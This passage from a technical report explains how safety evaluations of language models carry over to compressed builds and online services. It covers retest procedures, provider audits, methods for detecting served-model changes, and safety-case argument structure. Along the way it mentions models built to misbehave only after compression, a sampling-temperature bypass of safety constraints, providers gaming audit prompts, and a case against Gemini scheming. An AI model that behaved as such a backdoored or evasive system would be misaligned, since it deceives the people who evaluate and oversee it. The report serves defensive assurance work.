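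A developer can check how many edits survive compression without running any prompts. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes counting the edited weights whose rounded values differ before and after unlearning. If only a very low share of the edited weights differ, compression may have undone the unlearning, but a high share does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Rounding can erase other small, late corrections, such as a fix for a new jailbreak, so developers should retest these after compression. A malicious developer can also build a model that looks safe before compression and misbehaves only afterwards.

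### Which tests to repeat

The following procedure is for a compressed language model whose original has passed a full safety evaluation. The procedure's limits are judgements and do not come from a standard.

1. Record the build's hash, measured bits per weight, quantisation method and calibration data. If it stores fewer than four bits per weight, go straight to a full evaluation.
2. Run the original twice on the test prompts, using the prompt template and sampling settings planned for real use. This shows how many outcomes change without compression. The settings matter, since *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a case where lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to bypass a model's safety constraint.
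3. Run the compressed build on the same prompts, in full or on a sample, as the table below suggests.
4. Count the changes in each direction and calculate the net loss with its 95% interval. Do this for all prompts together, then separately for each language, social group and type of harm.

| Test passed by the original | What to run on the compressed build |
|---|---|
| Refusing requests that could cause severe harm, with and without jailbreaks | All of it |
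| Removed knowledge and late safety fixes | All of it |
| Open-ended answers about social groups | A sample at 8 bits, otherwise all of it |
| Answering harmless requests that sound alarming | A sample |
| Multiple-choice tests of bias and truthfulness | A sample |
| General ability | A sample |

If 10% of outcomes change, a random sample of 400 prompts gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and 1,000 prompts give about 2. The team can add prompts on which the original model was highly uncertain, because Hua and colleagues found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. It should score these separately, since mixing them with the random sample would inflate the estimated share of outcomes that change.

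A company with dozens of builds can use a quick screen to decide which to test first. The screen in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* checks for changes in how refusals begin. It flagged all ten dangerous builds and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. But its cutoffs came from the same data, so a low-risk rating should not replace the safety tests.

The team can accept the build if, for every property, the worst end of the 95% interval is a loss of less than 3 percentage points, the margin Ferrara uses for bias. Rare failures need a stricter limit. If the original complies with 1% of dangerous requests, a loss of 3 points would quadruple that rate. A limit of half a point would be more sensible, and checking it takes about 1,500 prompts if 1% of outcomes change.

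Any of these results should send the model back for full evaluation:

- a loss at or above the limit, with the whole interval on the side of a loss
- the return of removed knowledge or of a fault that developers had fixed
- a severely harmful answer to a prompt that the original refused in every run
- many answers that repeat the prompt or break off

In a full evaluation, the team treats the build as a new model and repeats every safety test without relying on the original model's results. If the interval is too wide to support a decision, the team should add new prompts, up to a number fixed in advance. If the result is still unclear, the team should evaluate the build in full.

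Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 50 change from refusal to compliance and 50 change the other way. The worst plausible loss is about 2 percentage points, so the build passes. If 60 change from refusal to compliance and 20 change the other way, as in the earlier example of generated text, the loss is 4 points, with an interval of about 2 to 6, and the build needs a full evaluation.

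## Linking safety evaluations to a model served online

People who use a model through an online service send requests through an API, the interface that connects other programs to the service, and receive an answer and a model name that the provider chose. Unlike a company that compresses a model itself, they usually can't hash the build or run the original beside it. To apply a published safety evaluation to the answer they receive, they need a chain of custody, an unbroken set of identifiers that links the snapshot the developer evaluated to the version now running.

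### What an outsider has to connect

First, the safety report has to name the model snapshot that produced its results. "GPT-5" is too vague because it refers to a product line, whereas "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to one snapshot. The service then has to return the same name with its answers. Many customers call the model through an alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the model behind DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" changed across ten documented releases in 19 months.

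Even if the evaluated and deployed models have the same snapshot name, the software around the weights may differ. For example, a report might show that a snapshot and its filter together block 98% of dangerous requests. If the provider later replaces the filter, the snapshot keeps its name, but the 98% figure may no longer hold. Outsiders therefore also need to know the provider's rules for when a change requires a new evaluation or narrows what the old one covers.

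Such rules matter most when the weights change. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, in theory and in experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. Good results before an update are therefore weak evidence that the model is aligned afterward.

### Two audits of public documents

Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders can make these connections at nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They scored each company on 29 questions, using only public documents, terms of service, ordinary API access and archived web pages from up to a year earlier. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score. Where all nine scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

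| What the company made public | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| An identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot customers can call | 1 |
| A way to trace an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 |

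Most companies publish safety results but do not tie them to a particular served version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its public report on the model's tests and risks, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify which of them produced the results. A customer who selects a dated snapshot therefore can't tell whether the published results apply to it.

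Public change logs only partly fill the gap. Eight of the nine companies keep one, but the logs cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Three or four of the nine companies document behaviour changes (the paper gives both figures), and two flag changes relevant to safety. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

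Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. Its model identifiers refer to fixed snapshots, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic no credit for tracing a response to an evaluation, because no public mechanism proves that the served weights, prompt and filters match those tested.

That standard is much stricter than being able to look up the right report. Their written definition requires only that an outsider can map a response to an evaluation using public information, and Anthropic's documents arguably come close to allowing this for Opus 4.7. The distinction matters because a company can fix a missing snapshot name by editing a document, but it needs the technical checks described below to prove what runs on its servers.

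The same distinction applies to Replicate, a hosting company and the best example in the audit. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. The researchers conclude that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served version is identical to the tested one. But Replicate reports the hash itself, so although the hash identifies the package unambiguously, customers still have to trust that Replicate ran that package.

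The other audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, comes from the 2026 ICML conference and covers 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. To pass, a provider's public documents had to identify the evaluated version, show customers which version was answering, and explain when a change in behaviour leads to re-evaluation or limits earlier safety claims. None of the 13 met all three conditions.

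The paper also reports four small tests of running services:

- whether a system steers a conversation towards safety without refusing, which a test that only counts refusals would miss
- whether DeepSeek V3 behaves differently at different API endpoints
- whether one deployment behaves differently in different languages
- whether answers change over 30 days of repeated prompts under deterministic settings

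Behaviour could vary in all four respects. The tests do not show how common such variation is, and some are more relevant to the chain of custody than others. A model can respond differently in Thai and English even if no one has changed it, so the language test mainly shows that an English evaluation has a limited scope. The 30-day test is more relevant because it checks whether behaviour changes while the model's name stays the same. But an outsider cannot tell whether new weights, a new filter or different hardware caused a change, because the provider has not tied the service to a particular evaluated version.

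Neither audit shows that the companies lack internal records. A provider may have a complete manifest for every server and share it with regulators in confidence, so Abraham and Bucknall treat a low score as missing public evidence, not a sign of misconduct. Their sources date mostly from May 2026, and some gaps may have closed since. But a hospital that wants to rely on a published refusal rate can't use records it hasn't seen. It has to ask the provider for them, test the service itself or drop the claim.

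### Which snapshots the system cards describe

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise. The two products have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted customers. The card notes which of the two was evaluated in each section.

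However, in the card's explanation of the tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model without safeguards, so the results reflect its underlying abilities. Elsewhere, the name means a product with more permissive safeguards. A test of the model without safeguards may overstate what a vetted customer can get it to do, and it is an even poorer guide to Fable. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the prompt of its own chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests. As with Moonshot's Enforcer, the improvement does not carry over to a service without those instructions.

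Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the introductory section of the card for the next version does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones, so the same default probably applies. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products have an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. Faster generation can involve different serving software or hardware, so a safety case that covers both modes needs evidence for each.

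In the Opus 4.7 card, some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they may not be the released snapshot's own. This is a cautious choice for a claim that the model is *not* capable of something. If the highest score is below the danger threshold and the released snapshot was in the group, the released snapshot is below it too. The same approach would be useless for a refusal rate, because the best rate among several snapshots could be much better than that of the released one.

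Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's for GPT-5 each name a model family, not a snapshot that customers can call. Readers can't tell from a family name whether the evaluation results came from the final snapshot, a near-final one or an earlier one.

A request can reach a different model from the one the customer chose. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request in the programming tool Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' answers. Through the API, flagged requests were refused, and evaluators could choose to retry them on Opus 4.8. Evaluators handled the fallback answers in two reasonable ways. Some left them out, so their results support claims about Fable 5 alone, and others included them, so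 their results support claims about what a customer would get.

Anthropic initially hid another Fable 5 safeguard from users. It limited the model's usefulness for developing advanced language models, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an outsider sampling 1,000 ordinary requests would have had only about a 26% chance of including an affected one. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company later announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason for the refusal.

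### What outside evaluators tested

Developers often give outside evaluators access before release, when the final snapshot may not exist yet. Anthropic gives them different iterations of a model, for example versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Evaluators can use the versions without this training to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but not to measure how often the released version refuses.

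METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked with both kinds of access. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final checkpoint (snapshot) and to a "railfree" version, presumably without guardrails. This is the clearest statement of the kind because readers can tell that the tests included the final weights. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text.

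The link is weaker for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the release. Its summary calls the model "Claude Mythos 5.2", but METR's later report on Anthropic calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early", which suggests that training or adjustment continued afterwards. METR judged the snapshot unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but that judgement could be out of date if the released version was more capable. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty by disclosing whether the weights changed after the test and, if they did, repeating a few of the tasks.

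Testing the public service after release avoids the problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that the organisation occasionally evaluates released models without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek-R1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports METR's tests of public models. Such tests measure the service as it was at the time, but they come too late to inform the release decision. Evaluators can run the full set of tests before release and repeat a small part of it on the public service.

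### Testing answers from a running service

An outside auditor doesn't need to trust a service's labels to check whether the service has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this check as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of the model and from the service, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

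One way to compare the sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a measure of similarity between two answers, such as the number of positions at which they have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the reference and y and y′ are answers from the service, then

MMD² = average similarity(x, x′) + average similarity(y, y′) − 2 × average similarity(x, y).

Suppose every answer is a single word. The reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the service returns "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two service answers match with probability 0.58, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.66. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if the distributions were identical. Because samples vary, the auditor then pools all the answers, splits them at random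 many times and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large as the observed one.

Small changes are hard to detect this way. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the method to smaller models in a scenario where a dishonest provider had replaced them with quantised copies. The test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference, stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a power of 0.05 would mean that the test flagged the changed model no more often than the original. The test could also flag an unchanged model, because two honest deployments of the same model sometimes differed a lot when they ran different serving software. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the provider changed the weights.

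For a safety claim, it is often better to measure the property itself. Let p₁ be the original refusal rate and p₂ the rate after a suspected change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each version. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 answers before the change and 430 after it. A fall from 95% to 94% would take more than 8,000 of each. The formula assumes independent samples, so it is slightly cautious when the auditor uses the same prompts both times.

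Regular monitoring needs a stricter threshold because the risk of a false alarm grows with repeated tests. For weekly tests, reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% per test cuts the risk of at least one false alarm in a year from 93% to about 5%, but raises the sample needed to detect a five-point fall from 430 to about 940.

Tracking token probabilities is a cheaper way to detect a change in the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests one token of output and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens. These values vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares their averages over time. Suppose one value normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an update shifts its average by 0.005. By the same kind of calculation, about 63 one-token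 requests before the update and 63 after it would have an 80% chance of revealing the shift. Comparing refusal rates would take hundreds of full answers and might not detect the update.

The method is so sensitive that even a new chip or a harmless software update can move the averages, which is a weakness in a safety case. It also works only if the API returns token probabilities. It is best used to decide when to run a more expensive safety test.

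Monitoring a closed model also usually can't show that the service matched the evaluated snapshot when monitoring began, however many samples an auditor takes. An auditor can run the published snapshot of an open-weight model as a reference, but the only reference for a closed model is usually the same service on an earlier day. Steady results then suggest only that the service has not changed since monitoring began.

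A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to a better model. Auditors can make this harder by using varied prompts that resemble ordinary requests. They also need permission to test, but six of the nine companies in the Silent Updates audit restrict benchmarking or have terms on competing products that could be read as restricting it. Cohere, which scored highest as a percentage of the points available to it, explicitly bans using its service for benchmarking.

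### Checks that need the weights or the provider

A trusted verifier that has the weights can recompute a random sample of the service's answers. This takes much less computation than generating them again, because the tokens are already known and the model can process a whole answer in one pass. Rounding makes an exact match unlikely on different hardware, so the verifier has to distinguish ordinary noise from the effects of a different model. In TOPLOC, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results while generating an answer, and the verifier compares it with its own results. DiFR can compare the chosen tokens with those the reference model would have picked using the same random seed.

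The number of answers to recompute depends on how rare a fault the auditor wants to find, as in the sampling calculation for the helicopter model. The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first. An auditor would need to recompute about 373 sampled answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected request, provided that recomputing an answer reliably reveals when the wrong version produced it. The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick. Any outsider with enough hardware can run this check on an open-weight model, as long as the host discloses the prompt template and sampling settings. For a closed model, the provider would have to give an auditor secure access to the weights.

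Attestation relies on secure hardware instead. When a server starts, a protected part of the chip hashes the software that loads and signs the hash with a key installed by the manufacturer. If that software also hashes the weights, a customer can compare the signed hashes with those in the safety report. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security, but the provider doesn't have to reveal the weights. Most of the work is in setting up the servers.

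Attestation doesn't test behaviour, so the report would still be valid if a faulty compiler had changed how the model behaves. It also covers only what runs inside the protected environment, so the provider can change a filter or router that runs elsewhere without affecting the signed hash. The customer's connection must be tied to the attested server. Otherwise the provider could show a report from one machine and send responses from another.

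A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider can supply a proof that those weights produced that output from that input. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

Creating a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so proving every answer from a large model is impractical. Many proof systems also work with integers rather than floating-point numbers, so the proof may cover a version of the model converted to integers. Someone then has to compare that version with the evaluated snapshot.

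| Check | Who can run it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sampled answers | Any customer, if the terms allow it | A change in behaviour | Misses small changes |
| Comparing token probabilities | Any customer, if the API returns them | A small numerical change | Harmless updates also trigger it |
| Recomputing answers | Anyone with the weights and settings | That sampled answers fit the evaluated weights | Closed models need a trusted auditor |
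| Attestation | Customers, once the provider supports it | Which software and weights a server loaded | Leaves out anything outside the protected environment |
| Cryptographic proof | Customers, once the provider supports it | That the committed weights produced an answer | Very high computing cost |

### Disclosure that respects providers' concerns

Security is one good reason for providers not to publish everything. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and the company encrypts its checkpoints and isolates its development systems more strictly. Each outside copy of such weights would be another target for thieves. Publishing a filter's exact rules would also help anyone trying to get past it.

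Developers may also withhold information to protect trade secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Serving methods are commercially valuable too, because a company that needs fewer chips for each answer can charge less.

Providers also make many small changes, often for safety reasons. If a company had to repeat a full evaluation before blocking each new jailbreak, users would be less safe in the meantime.

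None of these concerns applies to naming the evaluated snapshot. A provider can print the identifier in its system card, return it with every answer, and mark any result that came from another snapshot. It can also ask outside evaluators to do the same. These steps reveal nothing about how the model works and take almost no effort. Number formats are somewhat more sensitive, but Together AI already publishes them for each model it hosts. The six other hosts in the audit do not.

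A provider that must keep some details secret can publish a hash of the full deployment record, including the prompt, filters and software versions. It should add a long random number to the record before hashing, because otherwise a competitor could hash every plausible configuration until one matched. A computer can try 10,000 in well under a second. After an incident, the provider can give the record and the random number to a regulator, who recomputes the hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since publication, but not that the record was accurate.

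Filters can have their own version numbers. The system described in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) never alters a guardrail after releasing it. Each update becomes a new version that runs alongside the old ones, and a central program decides which version handles each customer's requests. A public log could then record that filter 41 replaced filter 40 on a certain date without revealing what either one blocks.

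Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for deciding which updates need more than a log entry. A change to a component such as a filter, prompt or router would require a logged disclosure. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A new dangerous capability, or a significant change in refusals, would require a full re-evaluation. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they acknowledge that providers could tune their models to a fixed set of test prompts. Secret or rotating prompts would reduce that risk.

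For the drift trigger, *RADE* (2026) suggests a flip rate, the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between consecutive versions, for example from answering to declining or passing the request to a person. If a filter update changes 12 of 10,000 outcomes, a reviewer can read all 12 in an afternoon. The flip rate doesn't detect when one answer is replaced by a wrong or harmful one, so the content of answers needs a separate check.

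Customers and researchers can keep records too. *Position*, a proposal for ICML to treat hosted models as versioned dependencies, recommends that authors whose main claims rely on such models attach a small drift audit, with a few test requests whose results should stay constant, such as a prompt the model should still refuse. A company that builds a product on a hosted model could run similar requests every day and save the returned identifiers with the answers.

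Where public disclosure isn't possible, an independent auditor can see the evidence in confidence. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. An auditor of the chain of custody could similarly publish only the snapshot's name, the dates covered and whether the servers matched the evaluated configuration. Abraham and Bucknall also recommend legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith for research or oversight, so that providers could not use their terms of service to block it.

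## Writing the argument and keeping it valid after changes

In a safety case, the traceability link is a separate claim that the listed safety results for the trained model also hold for the deployed version under stated conditions of use. Four sub-claims support this claim.

### The claim tree

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests and the conversion used the same snapshot | The same hash in every test report and in the manifest's first entry | One report may describe an earlier snapshot | Repeat that test or leave its result out |
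| 2. The record lists every step from the snapshot to the shipped build | A manifest in which each step's output is the next step's input | The serving program may rewrite the model as it loads | Save and hash the rewritten model, or switch the rewriting off |
| 3. Each named property survived those steps | A comparison or a fresh test for each property | The tests may have used single requests, while the service uses large batches | Repeat the tests at the batch sizes used in service |
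| 4. The version in use is the shipped build | A hash check when each server starts | The router may send some requests to servers with other settings | Log the build and settings behind every answer, and search the log for strays |

Sub-claim 3 splits into one claim per property, because converting the model can preserve its accuracy and still weaken its refusals. A case that names five properties therefore has eight sub-claims in total.

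A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite. The four defeaters in the table are undercutting. For example, if the tests used the wrong batch size, the property may still have survived, but the tests don't show that it did. A rebutting defeater for sub-claim 3 would be a logged answer to a request that the trained model always refused.

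Developers don't have to eliminate every defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses one that challenges the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day. The developer can show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system so that it no longer applies, or accept it openly as a residual risk. For example, a team using a chip maker's closed compiler may never see its internal steps. The team can record this as a residual doubt about sub-claim 2 and test more heavily under sub-claim 3.

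The four sub-claims do not by themselves guarantee the claim above them. A company hosting Kimi K2, for example, could satisfy all four and still lack Moonshot's Enforcer, which blocks calls to tools the model has not been offered. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), closes such gaps with a "side claim". In this method, the sub-claims and the side claim together should guarantee the claim above them, whereas many safety cases only aim to make it likely. Here the side claim is that nothing outside the shipped build makes the listed properties differ between the tests and the service.

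### Weighing the evidence

Evidence should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. It runs from −1, for evidence against the claim, through 0, for worthless evidence, to 1.

Suppose the claim is that an 8-bit model still refuses dangerous requests, and the evidence is an unchanged quality score. If the score would stay the same 95% of the time when the model still refuses and 80% of the time when it doesn't, the evidence has a weight of (0.95 − 0.80)/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.09. A paired test of refusals that passes 95% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second has a weight of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities,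 but even without numbers, it is useful to ask how often a bad conversion would pass the same test.

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates what a test measured from what the measurement means. For example, "no output differed by more than 0.003" is a measurement, while "the deployed version meets its accuracy requirement" is an inference from it that needs its own justification. The mistake in the R² budget for the helicopter weight estimator was in such an inference, not in the measurements.

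Doubts also add up across the tree. If a team is 95% confident in each of eight independent sub-claims, its confidence in all of them together is only 0.95⁸, or 66%. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − 8 × 0.05, or 60%. At 99% each, both figures are about 92%. These calculations are mainly useful for finding weak spots, because Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 methods for quantifying confidence which found that all of them could produce implausible results.

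### What AMLAS and the BIG argument add

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages, and the last covers deployment. At that stage, developers:

- check the assumptions they made about the target hardware
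- predict erroneous inputs and outputs and record them in a log
- test the integrated system in realistic scenarios, on the real hardware where possible
- monitor the system in use, with a planned response to each predicted error

The argument has two branches. One shows that the safety requirements still hold after integration, and the other shows that they continue to hold in operation. Developers repeat the stage for every later update.

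The deployment stage tests the integrated system against its requirements but does not require comparing the outputs of the trained and deployed models. This testing supports fresh verification better than it supports reusing old results, so a team that wants to reuse results has to add sub-claims 1 to 3 itself.

One of the AMLAS examples also shows how converting a model could disrupt the system around it. A pedestrian detector is right on 80% of video frames, so the car takes a majority vote over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right 94% of the time. Suppose an 8-bit version is also right on 80% of frames, but its errors last for several frames in a row. The vote would then correct far fewer errors. The list of properties should therefore include anything the rest of the system relies on, such as how errors cluster.

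*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to find those properties. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The framework places the AMLAS argument about the model under an argument about the safety of the whole system, and places both under ethical questions such as who bears the risk. Each technical requirement has to trace back to a possible harm.

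Their wildfire detector, a neural network on board a satellite, has two hazards. The emergency services might miss a fire, so the service must identify 95% of active fires in the images and locate them within 200 metres. They might also respond to a fire that doesn't exist, so false alerts must not exceed the current service's rate of about 52 a month. An engineer who compresses this network can take the properties for sub-claim 3 from the list. Overall accuracy alone would not be enough, because if almost all images contain no fire, it could stay high even when the compressed network misses most of the fires.

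### A safety case that did not define its system

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months assessing the case using Assurance 2.0 and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

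The top claim concerns "AI model X in deployment Y". The reviewers could not tell whether X meant only the language model or also its memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the software that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks). DeepMind's paper contained no model of the assured system, so the reviewers drew up their own, with 11 components. By their account, DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of these, the language model.

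Prompts, retrieved documents, memory and tools can all give a model information about its situation, so a model that shows little awareness in a narrow test might show more inside a company's network, even with identical weights. If it does, the side claim in the claim tree fails, because something outside the model makes a listed property differ between the tests and the service.

The case also had no firm expiry conditions. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to measurable criteria. Barrett and colleagues object that evidence about one version guarantees nothing about a slightly updated one unless someone controls the changes and repeats the relevant tests.

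The criticism applies to the published paper and does not show that DeepMind lacks a system model. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not establish whether the case had supported a release decision or was a research exercise. They judged it by the stricter standard of a release decision, but praised its unusually explicit argument. They advise developers to name the exact version, describe the prompts, tools and monitors used in the tests, and list the changes that would invalidate the case.

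### One language model from evaluation to release

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a language model, Larch, that answers customers' questions from the leaflets supplied with medicines. The safety team evaluated Larch at 16-bit precision on GPUs. The company wants to save money by serving an 8-bit build on another manufacturer's chips.

The team starts with sub-claim 1. The hashes in the test reports match the converted snapshot, except in the report on the unlearning that developers used to remove some patient records. That report describes a snapshot from a week earlier, so the team drops its result and tests the shipped build directly.

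For sub-claim 2, the manifest lists the quantisation, the compilation and the settings of the new serving program. It also shows that the new program stores intermediate results from earlier tokens in 8 bits, whereas the old one used 16, a change nobody had mentioned.

The team then assigns evidence to each property:

| Property | Limit | Evidence | Result for the 8-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data contained none of the test questions | No overlap | Training records | Conversion cannot affect it |
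| Larch sends customers with emergency symptoms to a doctor | Loss below 0.5 points | Both versions on 3,000 prompts | 9 answers worse, 8 better |
| Larch gives the correct dose | At least 95% right, and a loss below 3 points | Both versions on 1,000 questions | 24 answers worse, 10 better |
| Larch does not reveal the removed records | No leaks | Fresh test with 600 prompts | No leaks |
| Larch answers within three seconds | 99% of answers | Fresh measurement on the new chips | 99.4% |

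The first property concerns the model's history, so the old evidence still applies. The result for emergency symptoms also still applies, with a worst plausible loss of about 0.3 points. The evidence on patient records and speed comes from the shipped build, so it doesn't depend on the link to the trained model. Although none of the 600 prompts produced a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

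Doses seem fine at first, with 95.6% of answers right and a worst plausible loss of 2.5 points. But the team had decided beforehand to score long leaflets separately:

| Length of leaflet | Questions | Right at 16 bits | Right at 8 bits | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 pages | 800 | 780 | 778 | 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| Over 20 pages | 200 | 190 | 178 | 6.0 (2.2 to 9.8) |
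| All | 1,000 | 970 | 956 | 1.4 (0.3 to 2.5) |

The result does not hold for long leaflets. The company changed the number format and the hardware together, so the team runs the 8-bit weights on the old GPUs to separate the two effects. In that test, 189 of the 200 answers are right. The weights are therefore unlikely to be the cause, and the main suspected cause is the 8-bit storage of intermediate results.

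The team can now retest the deployed version or narrow the claim. Retesting makes sense if the build might still meet the requirement. With 178 correct answers out of 200, the true rate is probably between 85% and 93%, so more questions would almost certainly confirm that the build falls short of 95%. With 187 correct answers, the range would be 90% to 97%, which includes the required 95%, so a larger test would be worthwhile.

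So the team narrows the claim to leaflets of up to 20 pages and has the server pass longer ones to a pharmacist. The team must test this rule, including on leaflets of exactly 20 and 21 pages, and tell the pharmacists to expect extra work. If the team had picked the 20-page limit after seeing the results, it would also have to confirm the limit on new questions. Engineers could instead go back to 16-bit storage, but that would create another configuration for the team to check under sub-claims 2 and 3.

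For sub-claim 4, each server checks the build's hash when it starts and logs its settings with every answer. The final claim reads: "For leaflets of up to 20 pages, build 6f1a on the new chips, with the recorded settings and prompt template, meets the five listed requirements."

### What each kind of change reopens

A year later, the company may want to change almost any part of this arrangement. The table lists suggestions for how much of the argument to reassess after each change. No standard prescribes these choices. Aviation is stricter about hardware, since a new platform requires reassessing nearly all of EASA's implementation objectives.

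| Change | What to recheck | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | All four sub-claims and every behavioural property, as for a new model | Safety manager and an independent reviewer |
| Number format | Every named property, with full tests for severe harms, removed knowledge and late fixes | Safety manager |
| Compiler or kernel | Outputs against the tolerance at the batch sizes used in service, then the named properties if any output exceeds it | Conversion engineer, or the safety manager if the tolerance fails |
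| Hardware | The same as for a compiler, plus speed, memory and the start-up check | Safety manager |
| Prompt template | Every behavioural property, including tool calls and refusals | Product lead and safety manager |
| Routing | Which build and settings answer a sample of requests from every region and product | Operations lead, or the safety manager if a destination is new |

A new prompt template usually gets too little attention. It changes the model's input but not the weights or code, so comparing the old and new versions on identical tokens would show no difference. The team has to compare the whole answers each version gives to the same customer questions.

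Someone other than the person who makes a change should approve it. If a change is hard to test in advance, the company can use what AMLAS calls a shadow deployment. The new version receives real requests alongside the old one, but customers see only the old version's answers.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to improve a device they have already reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without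 a new submission for each one.

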